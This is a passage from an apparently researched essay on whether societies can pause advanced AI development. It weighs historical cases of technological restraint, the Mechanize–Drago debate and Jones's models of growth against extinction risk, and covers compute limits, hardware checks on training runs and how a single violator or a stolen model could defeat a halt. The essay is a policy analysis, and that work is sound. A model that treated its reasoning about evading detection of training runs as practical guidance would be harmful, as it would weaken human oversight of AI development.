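Grace concludes that economic forces are weak and that people make real choices about technology, two claims that need different evidence. Cases of friction, neglect and mistaken policy all support the claim about economic forces, including the eleven years in which nobody properly developed penicillin. The claim about choice needs cases of deliberate restraint, and Germany's nuclear phase-out or the ban on supersonic flight supports it much better than the American nuclear stall.

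Barnett's account of temporary pauses that become permanent falls between friction and deliberate restraint. Governments have to choose to pause for the first few months, but habit and the difficulty of proving safety can then make the pause permanent.

For AI, it may matter more whether a restriction stopped a technology's use or its development. Most of these restrictions kept people from using a technology and slowed its development only as a side effect. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether restricting use would work for AI, since a laboratory might make dangerous progress while selling very little. Geoengineering is the closest precedent, but its opponents were holding back a small field at an early stage, whereas many researchers had already built careers in AI by 2023.

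### Cases chosen because the technology stopped

Every list in this debate has a selection problem. AI Impacts looked for technologies that someone had resisted, and such cases alone can't show how often resistance succeeds. Suppose it had found ten good cases. If only 20 technologies had ever combined a large profit with a serious moral objection, resistance would have succeeded half the time. If there had been 2,000, it would have succeeded once in 200 attempts.

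Another comment on Heninger's essay for AI Impacts also complained that the essay listed successful bans and left out the failures. The commenter thought the failures mostly involved things that people could make or do cheaply and in secret, unlike nuclear power. If so, the record is more encouraging for advocates of a pause while advanced AI needs large data centres, and less so if the cost of building it falls, as Barnett expects. Heninger does include one failure, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which continued after the country signed a treaty banning such weapons.

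Fracking shows how a list can mislead even when every item on it is accurate. Grace and AI Impacts both include it because some countries restrict it. But the United States, which had a lot of gas to gain, fracked on a huge scale despite protests. A researcher who counted only the countries that refused would learn little about what countries do when the reward is large.

The bias matters when someone uses the cases to estimate the chance that governments will stop AI, but not when they need only one counterexample to the claim that societies never give up a profitable technology. Maas points out that historians overlook abandoned projects, so there may be more successes than any list shows, though the lists still omit failed attempts to stop a technology.

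A better test would start with technologies that faced serious objections and promised large private gains, and count how many went ahead. The technologies would have to be chosen without regard to what happened next. The closest thing in the debate is a short list in Barnett's essay, which includes both moratoriums that ended and moratoriums that lasted. Scientists soon resumed the work on recombinant DNA that they had suspended in 1974, and a 2014 pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. The 1958 pause in above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty, and bans on human cloning remain in force. Barnett picked these examples to illustrate the two outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often pauses last.

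## The reply of 2025 that only replaceable technologies can be stopped

By the autumn of 2025, opponents of a pause were answering the standard examples directly. In their essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues accept that people have stopped human cloning and nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but deny that this shows people have much control over technology. They argue that nuclear power was easy to constrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job about as well and almost as cheaply. For them, the real test is a technology that does something nothing else can do. If its advantage is quick and overwhelming, they expect every attempt to prevent its development to fail.

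On this view, the cases that Grace, Maas and AI Impacts collected could all be genuine examples of restraint and still be useless as precedents for AI. Barnett and colleagues think nothing could replace advanced AI, because a machine could in principle perform any task.

Mechanize is in the business of automation, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the essay's historical examples, most of which get only a sentence.

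### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power. The weapons are far more powerful than any conventional alternative, and "many countries" built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

The "many" countries that acquired nuclear weapons number ten. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that gained the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, so about two thirds of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Its measure of capacity is generous, because even a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium qualifies a country. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) instead counts countries that were interested in nuclear weapons. By coincidence it also finds 31, of which 16 launched a weapons programme and 10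 ended up with a deliverable weapon. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states.

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, explains the low number of nuclear-armed states in *the puzzle of non proliferation*, published in Asterisk. Most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that didn't have one, exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made cheating riskier. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more.

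A defender of Mechanize could reply that a nuclear-armed ally is a substitute for having one's own bomb. This is plausible for countries such as Germany and Japan. It also fits a survey in South Korea, reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026), which found that a majority want nuclear weapons amid doubts about American protection. But if an alliance can replace a bomb, then the bomb is not an example of an irreplaceable technology, and governments can create a substitute by signing a treaty. The reply also does not apply to Sweden, which gave up its weapons programme even though it was neutral.

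Some of the countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons gave up less than it seems. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026) studies countries that assemble the means to build a bomb but stop just short of building one. In 2024 a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation compared his country's position to having made a car's engine and gearbox separately. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that countries able to build nuclear weapons are less often targets in military disputes, so a country may get some of the protection of nuclear weapons without building them.

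International controls worked much worse on countries that already had nuclear weapons. The Americans and Soviets still had 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended. The world total has since fallen to an estimated 12,187, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that it will start rising again. The last three conferences to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty all ended without an agreed document.

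None of these controls existed when the first bomb was built, so the Manhattan Project is weak evidence about whether they could have prevented it. A Guardian article argued that a bomb in 1945 was unlikely and depended on a mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. The date may well have been an accident of the war, but physicists in several countries had understood the principle since 1939, and it is hard to believe that all their governments would have ignored it for long.

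### The printing press

Barnett and colleagues write that Catholic monarchies tried to limit printing through licensing and censorship but failed to curtail the growth of Protestantism. This shifts the subject from the press to a religious movement. The monarchies mostly wanted to control what printers published, and they used presses themselves. Spain and Italy did remain overwhelmingly Catholic, though the Inquisition probably contributed more to that than licensing did.

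Francis I of France came nearest to a real ban on printing in January 1535, when he prohibited all of it after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass. He withdrew the ban within weeks. Censorship of particular books lasted far longer, but CAGE Research Centre (2022) describes how creative people got around it by moving from places that suppressed the press to places that resisted censorship.

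The Ottoman Empire is a better test, but the Mechanize essay leaves it out. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin 2010) reports that the Ottomans quickly adopted new military technology but waited almost three centuries to permit printing in Arabic characters. The published version (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin 2012) attributes the delay to the sultans' reliance on religious authorities to legitimize their rule. Cheap books would have weakened those authorities. European rulers had stopped depending on the Church in this way more than a century before Gutenberg, so they had little reason to stop the press.

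If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the Ottoman Empire held back the printing press, one of the most important inventions in history, for longer than the United States has existed. Some historians doubt this. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) traces the belief in a ban to early modern European accounts and contrasts it with the surviving Ottoman documents. Demand may also have been weak. After printing in Ottoman Turkish began in Istanbul in 1727, printers there produced only 24 books by 1800, with about 13,000 copies in total. Scribes already supplied the market, so poor commercial prospects may have delayed printing as much as the sultans did.

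### Machinery and encryption

Britain's controls on machinery were older than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Parliament began to restrict the emigration of skilled workers in 1718 and banned the export of some textile machines in 1774. It lifted the restrictions on emigration in 1824 and the last export bans in 1843.

The controls did not keep the designs in Britain, as the essay says. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 having memorized the designs, and had a mill working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The Americans were about 21 years behind. The power loom took 29 years, from Edmund Cartwright's patent in 1785 to Francis Cabot Lowell's mill in Massachusetts in 1814. But the early British looms had worked badly, and Americans were short of capital and mechanics,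 so nobody can say how much of these delays the law caused. It probably caused some, since Slater had to leave England in secret.

American controls on encryption failed faster. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. The Clipper Chip, introduced in 1993, would have let officials decrypt phone calls, but it failed within about three years because hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

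Until the limits on exporting encryption ended in 2000, American companies often sold foreigners deliberately weakened software. Some of it used 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad by several years, though determined users could always get it.

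Britain and the United States both tried to keep a technology from foreigners while using it at home. Their failures are good evidence that a monopoly is hard to keep, but weaker evidence that a pause would fail, because in a pause the leading countries would stop developing the technology too. Slater could carry Arkwright's designs across the Atlantic only because Arkwright had been free to develop them.

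A technology is also harder to smuggle when it depends on materials that are hard to make in secret. A skilled mechanic can memorize a loom's design, and PGP was a computer file, but a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, conspicuous plants to make. Robichaud thinks computing power could be a similar bottleneck for AI, because training needs large clusters of computers that inspectors can find. A finished AI model is more like PGP, since a thief can copy it.

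### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They discount it because a clone takes decades to grow up, so any competitive advantage would come very slowly, and because only about one generation has passed since human cloning became feasible.

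The excuse is reasonable but limited, and the same delay weakens Grace's example of human genetic engineering. A government that cloned its best physicists might find that talent depends on more than genes. The commercial market is small because couples who want children usually have easier options. Early attempts would probably cause many failed pregnancies and sick babies, which gives doctors a strong reason to refuse even where the law allows it.

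But the excuse also makes cloning almost useless as evidence for either side. If a restriction on cloning has to last several generations before it counts, nobody alive today will see the result. Cloning has also been restricted for nearly thirty years already, which is a very long time in AI.

### Substitutes in the three main cases

Nuclear power fits the argument fairly well, since the United States and Germany both had other fuels to burn. But coal is a good substitute only if one ignores its air pollution, which accounted for most of the cost of the German closures and was not included in electricity bills. A technology can therefore be stopped if the people making the decision believe it has a good substitute, even if they are wrong.

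The argument also implies that countries with few other fuels should be less willing to give up reactors. France and Japan, which have little domestic oil or gas, fit this prediction. Italy fits less well, because it also depends on imported fuel but went without reactors for decades. It replaced them partly by importing nuclear electricity from France.

GM crops best fit the claim that only replaceable technologies can be stopped. European governments kept them out of fields where conventional seed does well enough, but the same governments, facing the same public, allowed imports of the GM soy that livestock farmers could not cheaply replace.

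Supersonic flight shows that a technology can be "unique" and still easy to give up if hardly anyone will pay for it. Supersonic aircraft had no substitute in the sense that no subsonic jet can fly from New York to Los Angeles in two hours, but Concorde's record suggests that few passengers would have paid for the time saved.

Good substitutes explain why countries lost little by refusing these technologies, but not why they refused them. Companies routinely adopt replaceable technologies without being stopped. In these cases, governments acted only in response to an accident, a protest movement or loud noise, and even after Chernobyl, most countries with nuclear reactors did not close them.

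The argument is stronger as a prediction of when restraint will weaken. Interest in nuclear power revived in Italy, Belgium and the United States once its electricity became more valuable, though Germany still closed its last reactors.

### Drago's objection

Luke Drago replied to the Mechanize essay three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (2025). The title is Drago's name for the belief that the path of technology is predestined, so nobody is to blame for speeding it up. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users and help them stay employable, so both sides have a business interest in the dispute.

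Drago's main complaint is that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They begin by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. When they discuss nuclear power and cloning, they defend only the claim that people cannot hold back a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago says this narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology had such advantages if it arrives and lacked them if people stop it.

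Narrowing a claim is reasonable when the conditions are clear, as in the rule that water boils at 100°C at standard atmospheric pressure. But Barnett and colleagues never say how large an advantage has to be to count as overwhelming, or how soon it has to arrive to count as quick. If governments halted advanced AI for forty years, a supporter of the claim could say that AI had not offered a big enough advantage, and nothing in the essay would rule that out.

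To make the claim testable, someone would have to fix the measure of advantage before knowing the outcome. A historian could list technologies that somebody seriously tried to restrict, and then score each one using only documents written before the result was clear:

- the expected gain over the best substitute, as a share of national income or in military terms
- the number of years before the gain would arrive
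- the share of it that would go to whoever made the decision

The historian would also have to define failure in advance. Control of nuclear weapons failed if one country building them counts as failure, but partly succeeded if the measure is how many of the countries able to build them did so. The claim would then be false if people had often held back the high-scoring technologies for, say, thirty years.

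Forecasts of nuclear proliferation come close to such a test. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Robichaud cites a survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, most of which treated further spread as inevitable. In February 1963 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years. Kennedy then publicly warned of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

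By 1973 only two of McNamara's eight countries, China and Israel, had nuclear weapons. India and South Africa built them later, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. These forecasters judged how attractive the bomb was before they knew how many countries would forgo it, and they greatly overestimated how many would build it. Their error is evidence against the idea that decisive technologies spread to everyone able to build them, but not against the idea that somebody will always build them first.

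### Making a substitute on purpose

Drago also points out that people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Governments then subsidised wind and solar power while they were still uncompetitive, and engineers made them cheap. Drago says that renewables now supply close to half of all electricity. The worldwide share is about a third, but Drago is right that their cost has fallen.

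This is a useful correction to Barnett and colleagues, who treat the supply of substitutes as a given. But it also supports their case in one respect, because no industrial country gave up fossil fuels while they were irreplaceable, even after scientists had warned about the climate for decades. Countries started to use less coal once they had other fuels to burn or other sources of power to build.

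Drago wants a similar approach to AI, with tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and powerful systems limited to narrow fields such as biology. If such tools could cure diseases and speed up science, people would lose less by refusing more dangerous AI. Barnett and colleagues had already argued against this approach, using the example of cleaning. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They seem right that full automation would outcompete tools that assist workers where labour is the main cost. The example is less relevant to research, where a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins may be worth more than an additional worker.

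### Whether societies converge on the same inventions

Barnett and colleagues support the argument about substitutes with a broader one about invention. They say that people discover the "tech tree", the sequence in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and have little control over its shape. Their evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876.

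These cases show that if one inventor abstains, it will usually make little difference, because another is close to the same invention. They do not show what happens when a law stops every inventor, since nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray.

Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed apart for more than 10,000 years and still had much in common when they met. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, money, bureaucrats and professional armies. Drago answers that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but they could have pushed wheelbarrows. This is good evidence that a society can overlook something useful, though there is no sign that the Aztecs rejected wheeled transport because of its dangers.

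In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who published a survey of abandoned technologies in 2022, thinks determinists are too quick to dismiss odd cases from premodern societies by saying that those societies were not properly technological. The title refers to a man who says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge and, when he meets one who does, decides that he is no true Scotsman.

Maas tries several criteria for classifying societies, such as monumental buildings, lasting art, the welfare of the people, or survival against rivals, and finds that each includes or excludes the wrong ones. Some are also circular. If a civilisation is defined as a society with writing and stone temples, then all civilisations have necessarily converged on both. That definition would exclude Cahokia, a large and complex society on the Mississippi that had no writing.

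The most serious candidate is to count only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism makes technical change more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that historians cannot agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution, so they cannot say which earlier inventions led to it. That answers the question of which societies to include, but not Heilbroner's main point, since competition between companies and states may have narrowed the choices after 1800. Maas accepts that recent cases can teach more about the present.

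Barnett and colleagues cannot easily use Heilbroner's defence, because they rely on the Aztecs as evidence and so should also accept evidence from premodern societies that contradicts their theory. Even so, Maas's evidence mainly shows that societies took different routes, not that many of them saw a large advantage and deliberately rejected it.

### Whether delay would be enough

Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating" a transformative technology may be possible. They deny only that people can forgo it forever. In 2023, Barnett himself thought governments might well hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Many advocates of a pause ask only for delay, so the two sides may not disagree on their main practical question.

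How much a delay is worth depends on what people do with it. Suppose that making superintelligence safe needs *S* more years of research at the present pace, and that without a pause it will arrive in *T* years. During the pause, safety research goes on at a fraction *r* of its usual speed, perhaps because researchers cannot study the newest systems. The pause then has to last:

(*S* − *T*) ÷ *r* years

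The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows how long safety research will really need. If it needs 15 years and superintelligence is 3 years away, a 12-year pause is enough when the research continues at full speed, and a 24-year pause when it runs at half speed. Export controls on machinery may have caused a delay that long, and the ban on human cloning already has, but the controls on encryption would have been too short. If safety research needs 100 years, the pause at half speed would have to last 194 years, and the five examples give little reason to expect one that long.

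Grace would probably accept a delay of the right length. MIRI is harder to satisfy because it thinks a single project that broke the halt could kill everyone. It would not consider a halt successful if nine countries ended up with superintelligence, even though having only nine nuclear-armed states is a success by the standards of 1963. Other people object to full automation at any date because it would leave human workers with nothing to bargain with. For them too, a delay would only postpone the outcome they oppose.

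For everyone else, the concession moves the dispute from whether a pause can work to whether it would do more good than harm. Barnett and colleagues think it would not, because automation could bring medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, and a delay would bring them too late for some people now alive. This is a serious argument, but *Water Above the Ocean*, a blog whose author largely agrees that technology determines how societies turn out, complains that they spend only a paragraph and a half on the benefits of automation and offer no evidence for them. They also do not weigh those benefits against the chance that a later start would be safer.

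## Whether restraint would hold against the gains expected from superintelligence

Societies gave up fairly small sums in the three main cases compared with what many people expect from advanced AI. Jeffrey Heninger estimates the saving from American nuclear power over coal at $16 billion a year, which is about 0.05% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, output would be about $300 billion higher in the first year. After ten years of compounding, annual output would be about $3 trillion higher, nearly 200 times Heninger's figure, even if the economy had otherwise not grown.

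### How much AI might add

Economists disagree widely about whether one percentage point is realistic. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites two estimates for the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7. At the other extreme, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes growth of 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, a deliberately optimistic assumption about AI.

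| Extra growth each year | Extra US output in the tenth year | Multiple of the $16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (Acemoglu's upper limit) | $0.3 trillion | 19 |
| 0.7 points (Aghion and Bunel) | $2.2 trillion | 140 |
| 1 point (the example above) | $3.1 trillion | 200 |
| 8 points (Jones's assumption) | $35 trillion | 2,200 |

The table treats productivity growth as output growth, which is accurate enough for such a rough comparison. Even at Acemoglu's upper limit, the gain after ten years would be 19 times the nuclear saving.

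Large improvements in AI may raise output much less than one would expect, because most work consists of several tasks that depend on each other. Suppose that a product needs two tasks, and that total output is

output = 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. If both are 2, output is 1. If AI makes the first task a hundred times more productive, output rises only to 1.98, and no further improvement in that task can push it past 2. Economists call the slower task a weak link.

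Jones and Tonetti built a model of the American economy on this principle. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. The second result is not a literal forecast, but it shows how much growth depends on whether machines eventually take over the last few tasks.

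They also calculated that the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. This suggests that a ban on all further automation would be extremely expensive, though few advocates of a pause want one. The figure is uncertain because the researchers relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated each year.

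In a sceptical calculation, Jones estimates that total output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of the economy's inputs. For the United States that is $5.7 trillion a year, but the increase would take decades. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's article, and the blogger is managing editor of the journal that published it.

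Companies are already spending as if they expect large gains. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of this spending would happen without AI, and the rest shows only what the companies expect to earn.

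A pause would forgo only part of the gain from AI, because people could still use the systems it permitted. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants an indefinite limit on the computation used to train AI systems, argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems below that limit. If he is right, the figures in the table greatly overstate the temptation to abandon a pause. But AI companies evidently disagree, since they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on more capable systems.

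### Who would keep the gain

A very large gain does not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology, because those who pay for it may receive little of the benefit. A country that paid for geoengineering, for example, would receive at most about 1% of the benefit. AI developers, however, can charge their users. If they kept 5% of a $3 trillion gain, they would earn $150 billion a year, more than nine times the whole saving Heninger estimated for nuclear power.

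The companies have not earned this money yet. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that four of the five biggest spenders on AI infrastructure had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. Competition may also force prices down and pass most of the gain to users. But an industry that has already spent so much has a strong reason to fight a halt, whereas American utilities willingly cancelled many of their reactors.

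Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody will keep any gain from a superintelligence that kills its users. Readers who think the danger is lower can reply that the more of the gain the developers keep, the less everyone else loses by stopping them. A voter who expects AI to bring higher electricity bills and perhaps unemployment has little reason to protect Microsoft's profits. Opponents of the supersonic airliner won partly because most taxpayers would never have flown on it.

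### How soon it would arrive

An AI company can earn money from a new model much sooner than a utility could from a reactor. Politicians who permit AI may therefore see some of the benefits before the next election, which makes it harder for them to refuse permission.

The whole economy would gain more slowly than the companies' revenue would grow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that weak links delay the large gains until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. But weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software could help someone hack the financial system long before it could run a factory. Advocates of a pause can use this argument, since it implies that the dangers may grow faster than the benefits for some years.

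Delaying AI would be costly even if its gains came slowly. If AI added one percentage point to growth every year, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower in every later year for as long as the effect lasted. At today's prices, that is a loss of $300 billion a year. At Acemoglu's upper limit, the loss would be $30 billion a year, still almost twice the nuclear figure. Governments might accept such a loss, but none of the three main cases shows one doing so.

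### Rival governments

Countries that gave up reactors, supersonic airliners or GM crops did not have to worry much if others went ahead with them. Germany stayed rich and bought electricity from its neighbours. A government that halted AI while a rival continued might fall behind in code-breaking, weapons design and military planning, and it could not make up the difference with imports.

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, and most countries able to build them did not. But many of those countries relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and the leading powers all built the bomb. An AI halt would have to bind the United States and China, which can hardly rely on each other's AI for protection. It would therefore need something more like the US-Soviet arms control treaties, which limited arsenals both sides already had.

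Advocates answer that the equipment for advanced AI is unusually easy to control. A few companies dominate advanced chip production, so the governments of the countries where they are based could restrict the supply of chips if they agreed to. Aguirre proposes national and international limits on computation, with security measures built into the hardware to check that users obey them.

A rough calculation shows why large training runs are hard to hide. Aguirre puts the computation needed to match typical human performance on a wide range of intellectual tasks at about 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds:

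10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million) ≈ 3,900 chips

A training run a hundred times larger would need about 390,000 such chips, and more in practice because they never all run at full speed. A developer would need fewer of the newer, faster chips, but would still need a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Such a building is easy to find by satellite or through power companies, but neither can show what its computers are doing, so Aguirre wants the checks built into the chips.

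These controls would work best if governments introduced them early. In early 2024, Aguirre proposed stopping at about the level of the best models then available, and companies have since gone well past it. A government that adopted that limit now would have to withdraw products that many people use, which is harder than preventing their development. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also let smaller groups reach any fixed level of ability, as Barnett warned in 2023.

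### When one violation is enough

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts fears that a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone. If he is right, a success rate that was good enough for nuclear reactors would be too low for AI.

Suppose that 20 companies and governments could build superintelligence, and that each has a 0.5% chance of breaking a halt in any given year. Over 20 years, about 18 of the 20 would comply throughout. That would be a great success for a treaty on nuclear weapons. But the chance that all 20 would comply is only 13%:

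0.995^(20 × 20) = 0.13

With five capable developers instead of 20, the chance of full compliance rises to 61%. Controlling the chip supply would therefore be valuable even if it never led to a violator being caught, because fewer developers would be able to break the halt.

The calculation also assumes that every violation succeeds. Training a large model takes months, and inspectors who found an illegal project halfway through could shut it down. Someone secretly building a reactor would run the same risk, but a thief who copied a finished AI model would avoid it by skipping the training. An effective halt would therefore have to protect existing models from theft as well as prevent the training of new ones.

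Some people doubt that one system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If other AI systems could help contain it, or if the main dangers come from the number of systems in use, an imperfect restriction would still prevent a good deal of harm. The people who most want a halt usually believe one system would be enough, so they hold a halt to a much stricter standard than any of the historical restrictions met.

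### How much danger the gains could justify

The expected gain depends on how dangerous people think AI is. In Katja Grace's extreme case, the machine would probably destroy its builders and is therefore worthless to them. At lower levels of danger, a society has to decide how much risk to accept for a given increase in wealth. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this choice twice.

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) models an economy in which some new technologies make people richer and others threaten their lives. The simplest version of the model, in Jones's 2011 working paper of the same name, divides life into youth and old age. When young, each generation chooses how fast the economy will grow, and faster growth reduces that generation's chance of surviving into old age.

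The best choice depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ (gamma). It measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The model compares the value of a year of life with a year's consumption, meaning what a person spends on goods and services in that year. When γ is above 1, the ratio is

*v* = *k* × *c*^(γ − 1) − 1 ÷ (γ − 1)

where *c* is consumption and *k* is a constant that makes life better than death. With γ = 2, this is *k* × *c* − 1, so *v* rises steadily as people get richer. People who already have plenty gain little from buying more, but a great deal from living longer to enjoy it.

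In the simple model, when γ is 0.5 and the danger is mild, each generation should keep making itself five times as rich as the last. When γ is 1 or more, growth should slow and eventually stop. In a more realistic version, where researchers can also invent things that save lives, concern for safety may slow growth from 4% to 1% a year but never ends it.

This may help explain why rich countries have been willing to give up some profitable technologies. It cannot be the whole explanation, because France was about as rich as Germany and kept its reactors.

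Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applies the same idea to AI that might cause human extinction. The numbers that follow come from the 2023 working paper. AI raises consumption by *g* a year, but in each year there is also a probability δ (delta) that it kills everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × *v* ≤ *g*

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, *v* rises, and they should stop when it reaches *g* ÷ δ. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6.

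With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. If γ is 2, *k* has to be 7 for *v* to start at 6, taking present consumption as 1. Then 7*c* − 1 = 10 gives *c* = 1.57, so people should use the AI until they are 57% richer. With lower risk aversion they should continue for much longer:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use at 1% risk a year | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% risk a year |
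|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people with low risk aversion should accept a one-in-three overall chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times as rich. If the yearly risk is 2%, even they should never start using AI. Jones chose the two risk levels only as illustrations, but they show that a fairly small disagreement about danger can matter more than a huge difference in expected wealth.

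The rule also gives the highest risk at which AI is worth using, *g* ÷ 6 for an average American. That is about 1.7% a year with growth of 10%, and about one in 600 a year if AI added only one percentage point. People who expect modest gains should therefore be more willing to support a pause than people who expect enormous ones, if both groups see the same danger. But those who expect modest gains usually see less danger, because many of them doubt that AI will become powerful enough to be either very useful or very dangerous. Jones also thinks large benefits and large dangers go together.

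### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second model, society makes one decision to adopt AI or reject it, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept:

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
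| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more danger than very fast growth, because the satisfaction they can get from spending is limited. The size of the gain in dollars matters much less to them than their chance of staying alive.

Longer life has the opposite effect. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 to 200 years, and even people with a γ of 3 should accept a risk of more than one in four. Giving future generations more weight strengthens the effect if they would also live longer. This supports Barnett and colleagues, who object to a pause mainly because it would delay medical cures.

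But the only choices in the model are to adopt AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has made the technology less dangerous. If AI would immediately halve a death rate of 1%, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of the population. In Jones's model, this is as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction. Ignoring the smaller loss of income, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about five percentage points. Many people would accept a smaller reduction, because they think the end of humanity is much worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

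### Why companies might choose differently

Jones's models describe what a society should choose if one decision-maker weighed everyone's interests, not what competing companies will do. Jones gives a similar warning in Gilson (2024), *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, and adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

Even a cautious company may go ahead with superintelligence because stopping alone achieves little. Suppose five equal competitors each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of extinction. A company that drops out loses all its future profit, and the risk falls only from 1% to 0.8%. If its customers move to the other four and help them grow faster, the risk may hardly fall at all. Each company could prefer that all five stop and still be unwilling to stop first.

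Governments face a similar problem, and differences in wealth make it worse. If γ is 2, the average American should accept an extinction risk of at most 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. A poor country might therefore reasonably refuse a halt that a rich one wants, even though extinction would affect both.

### The evidence of 2026

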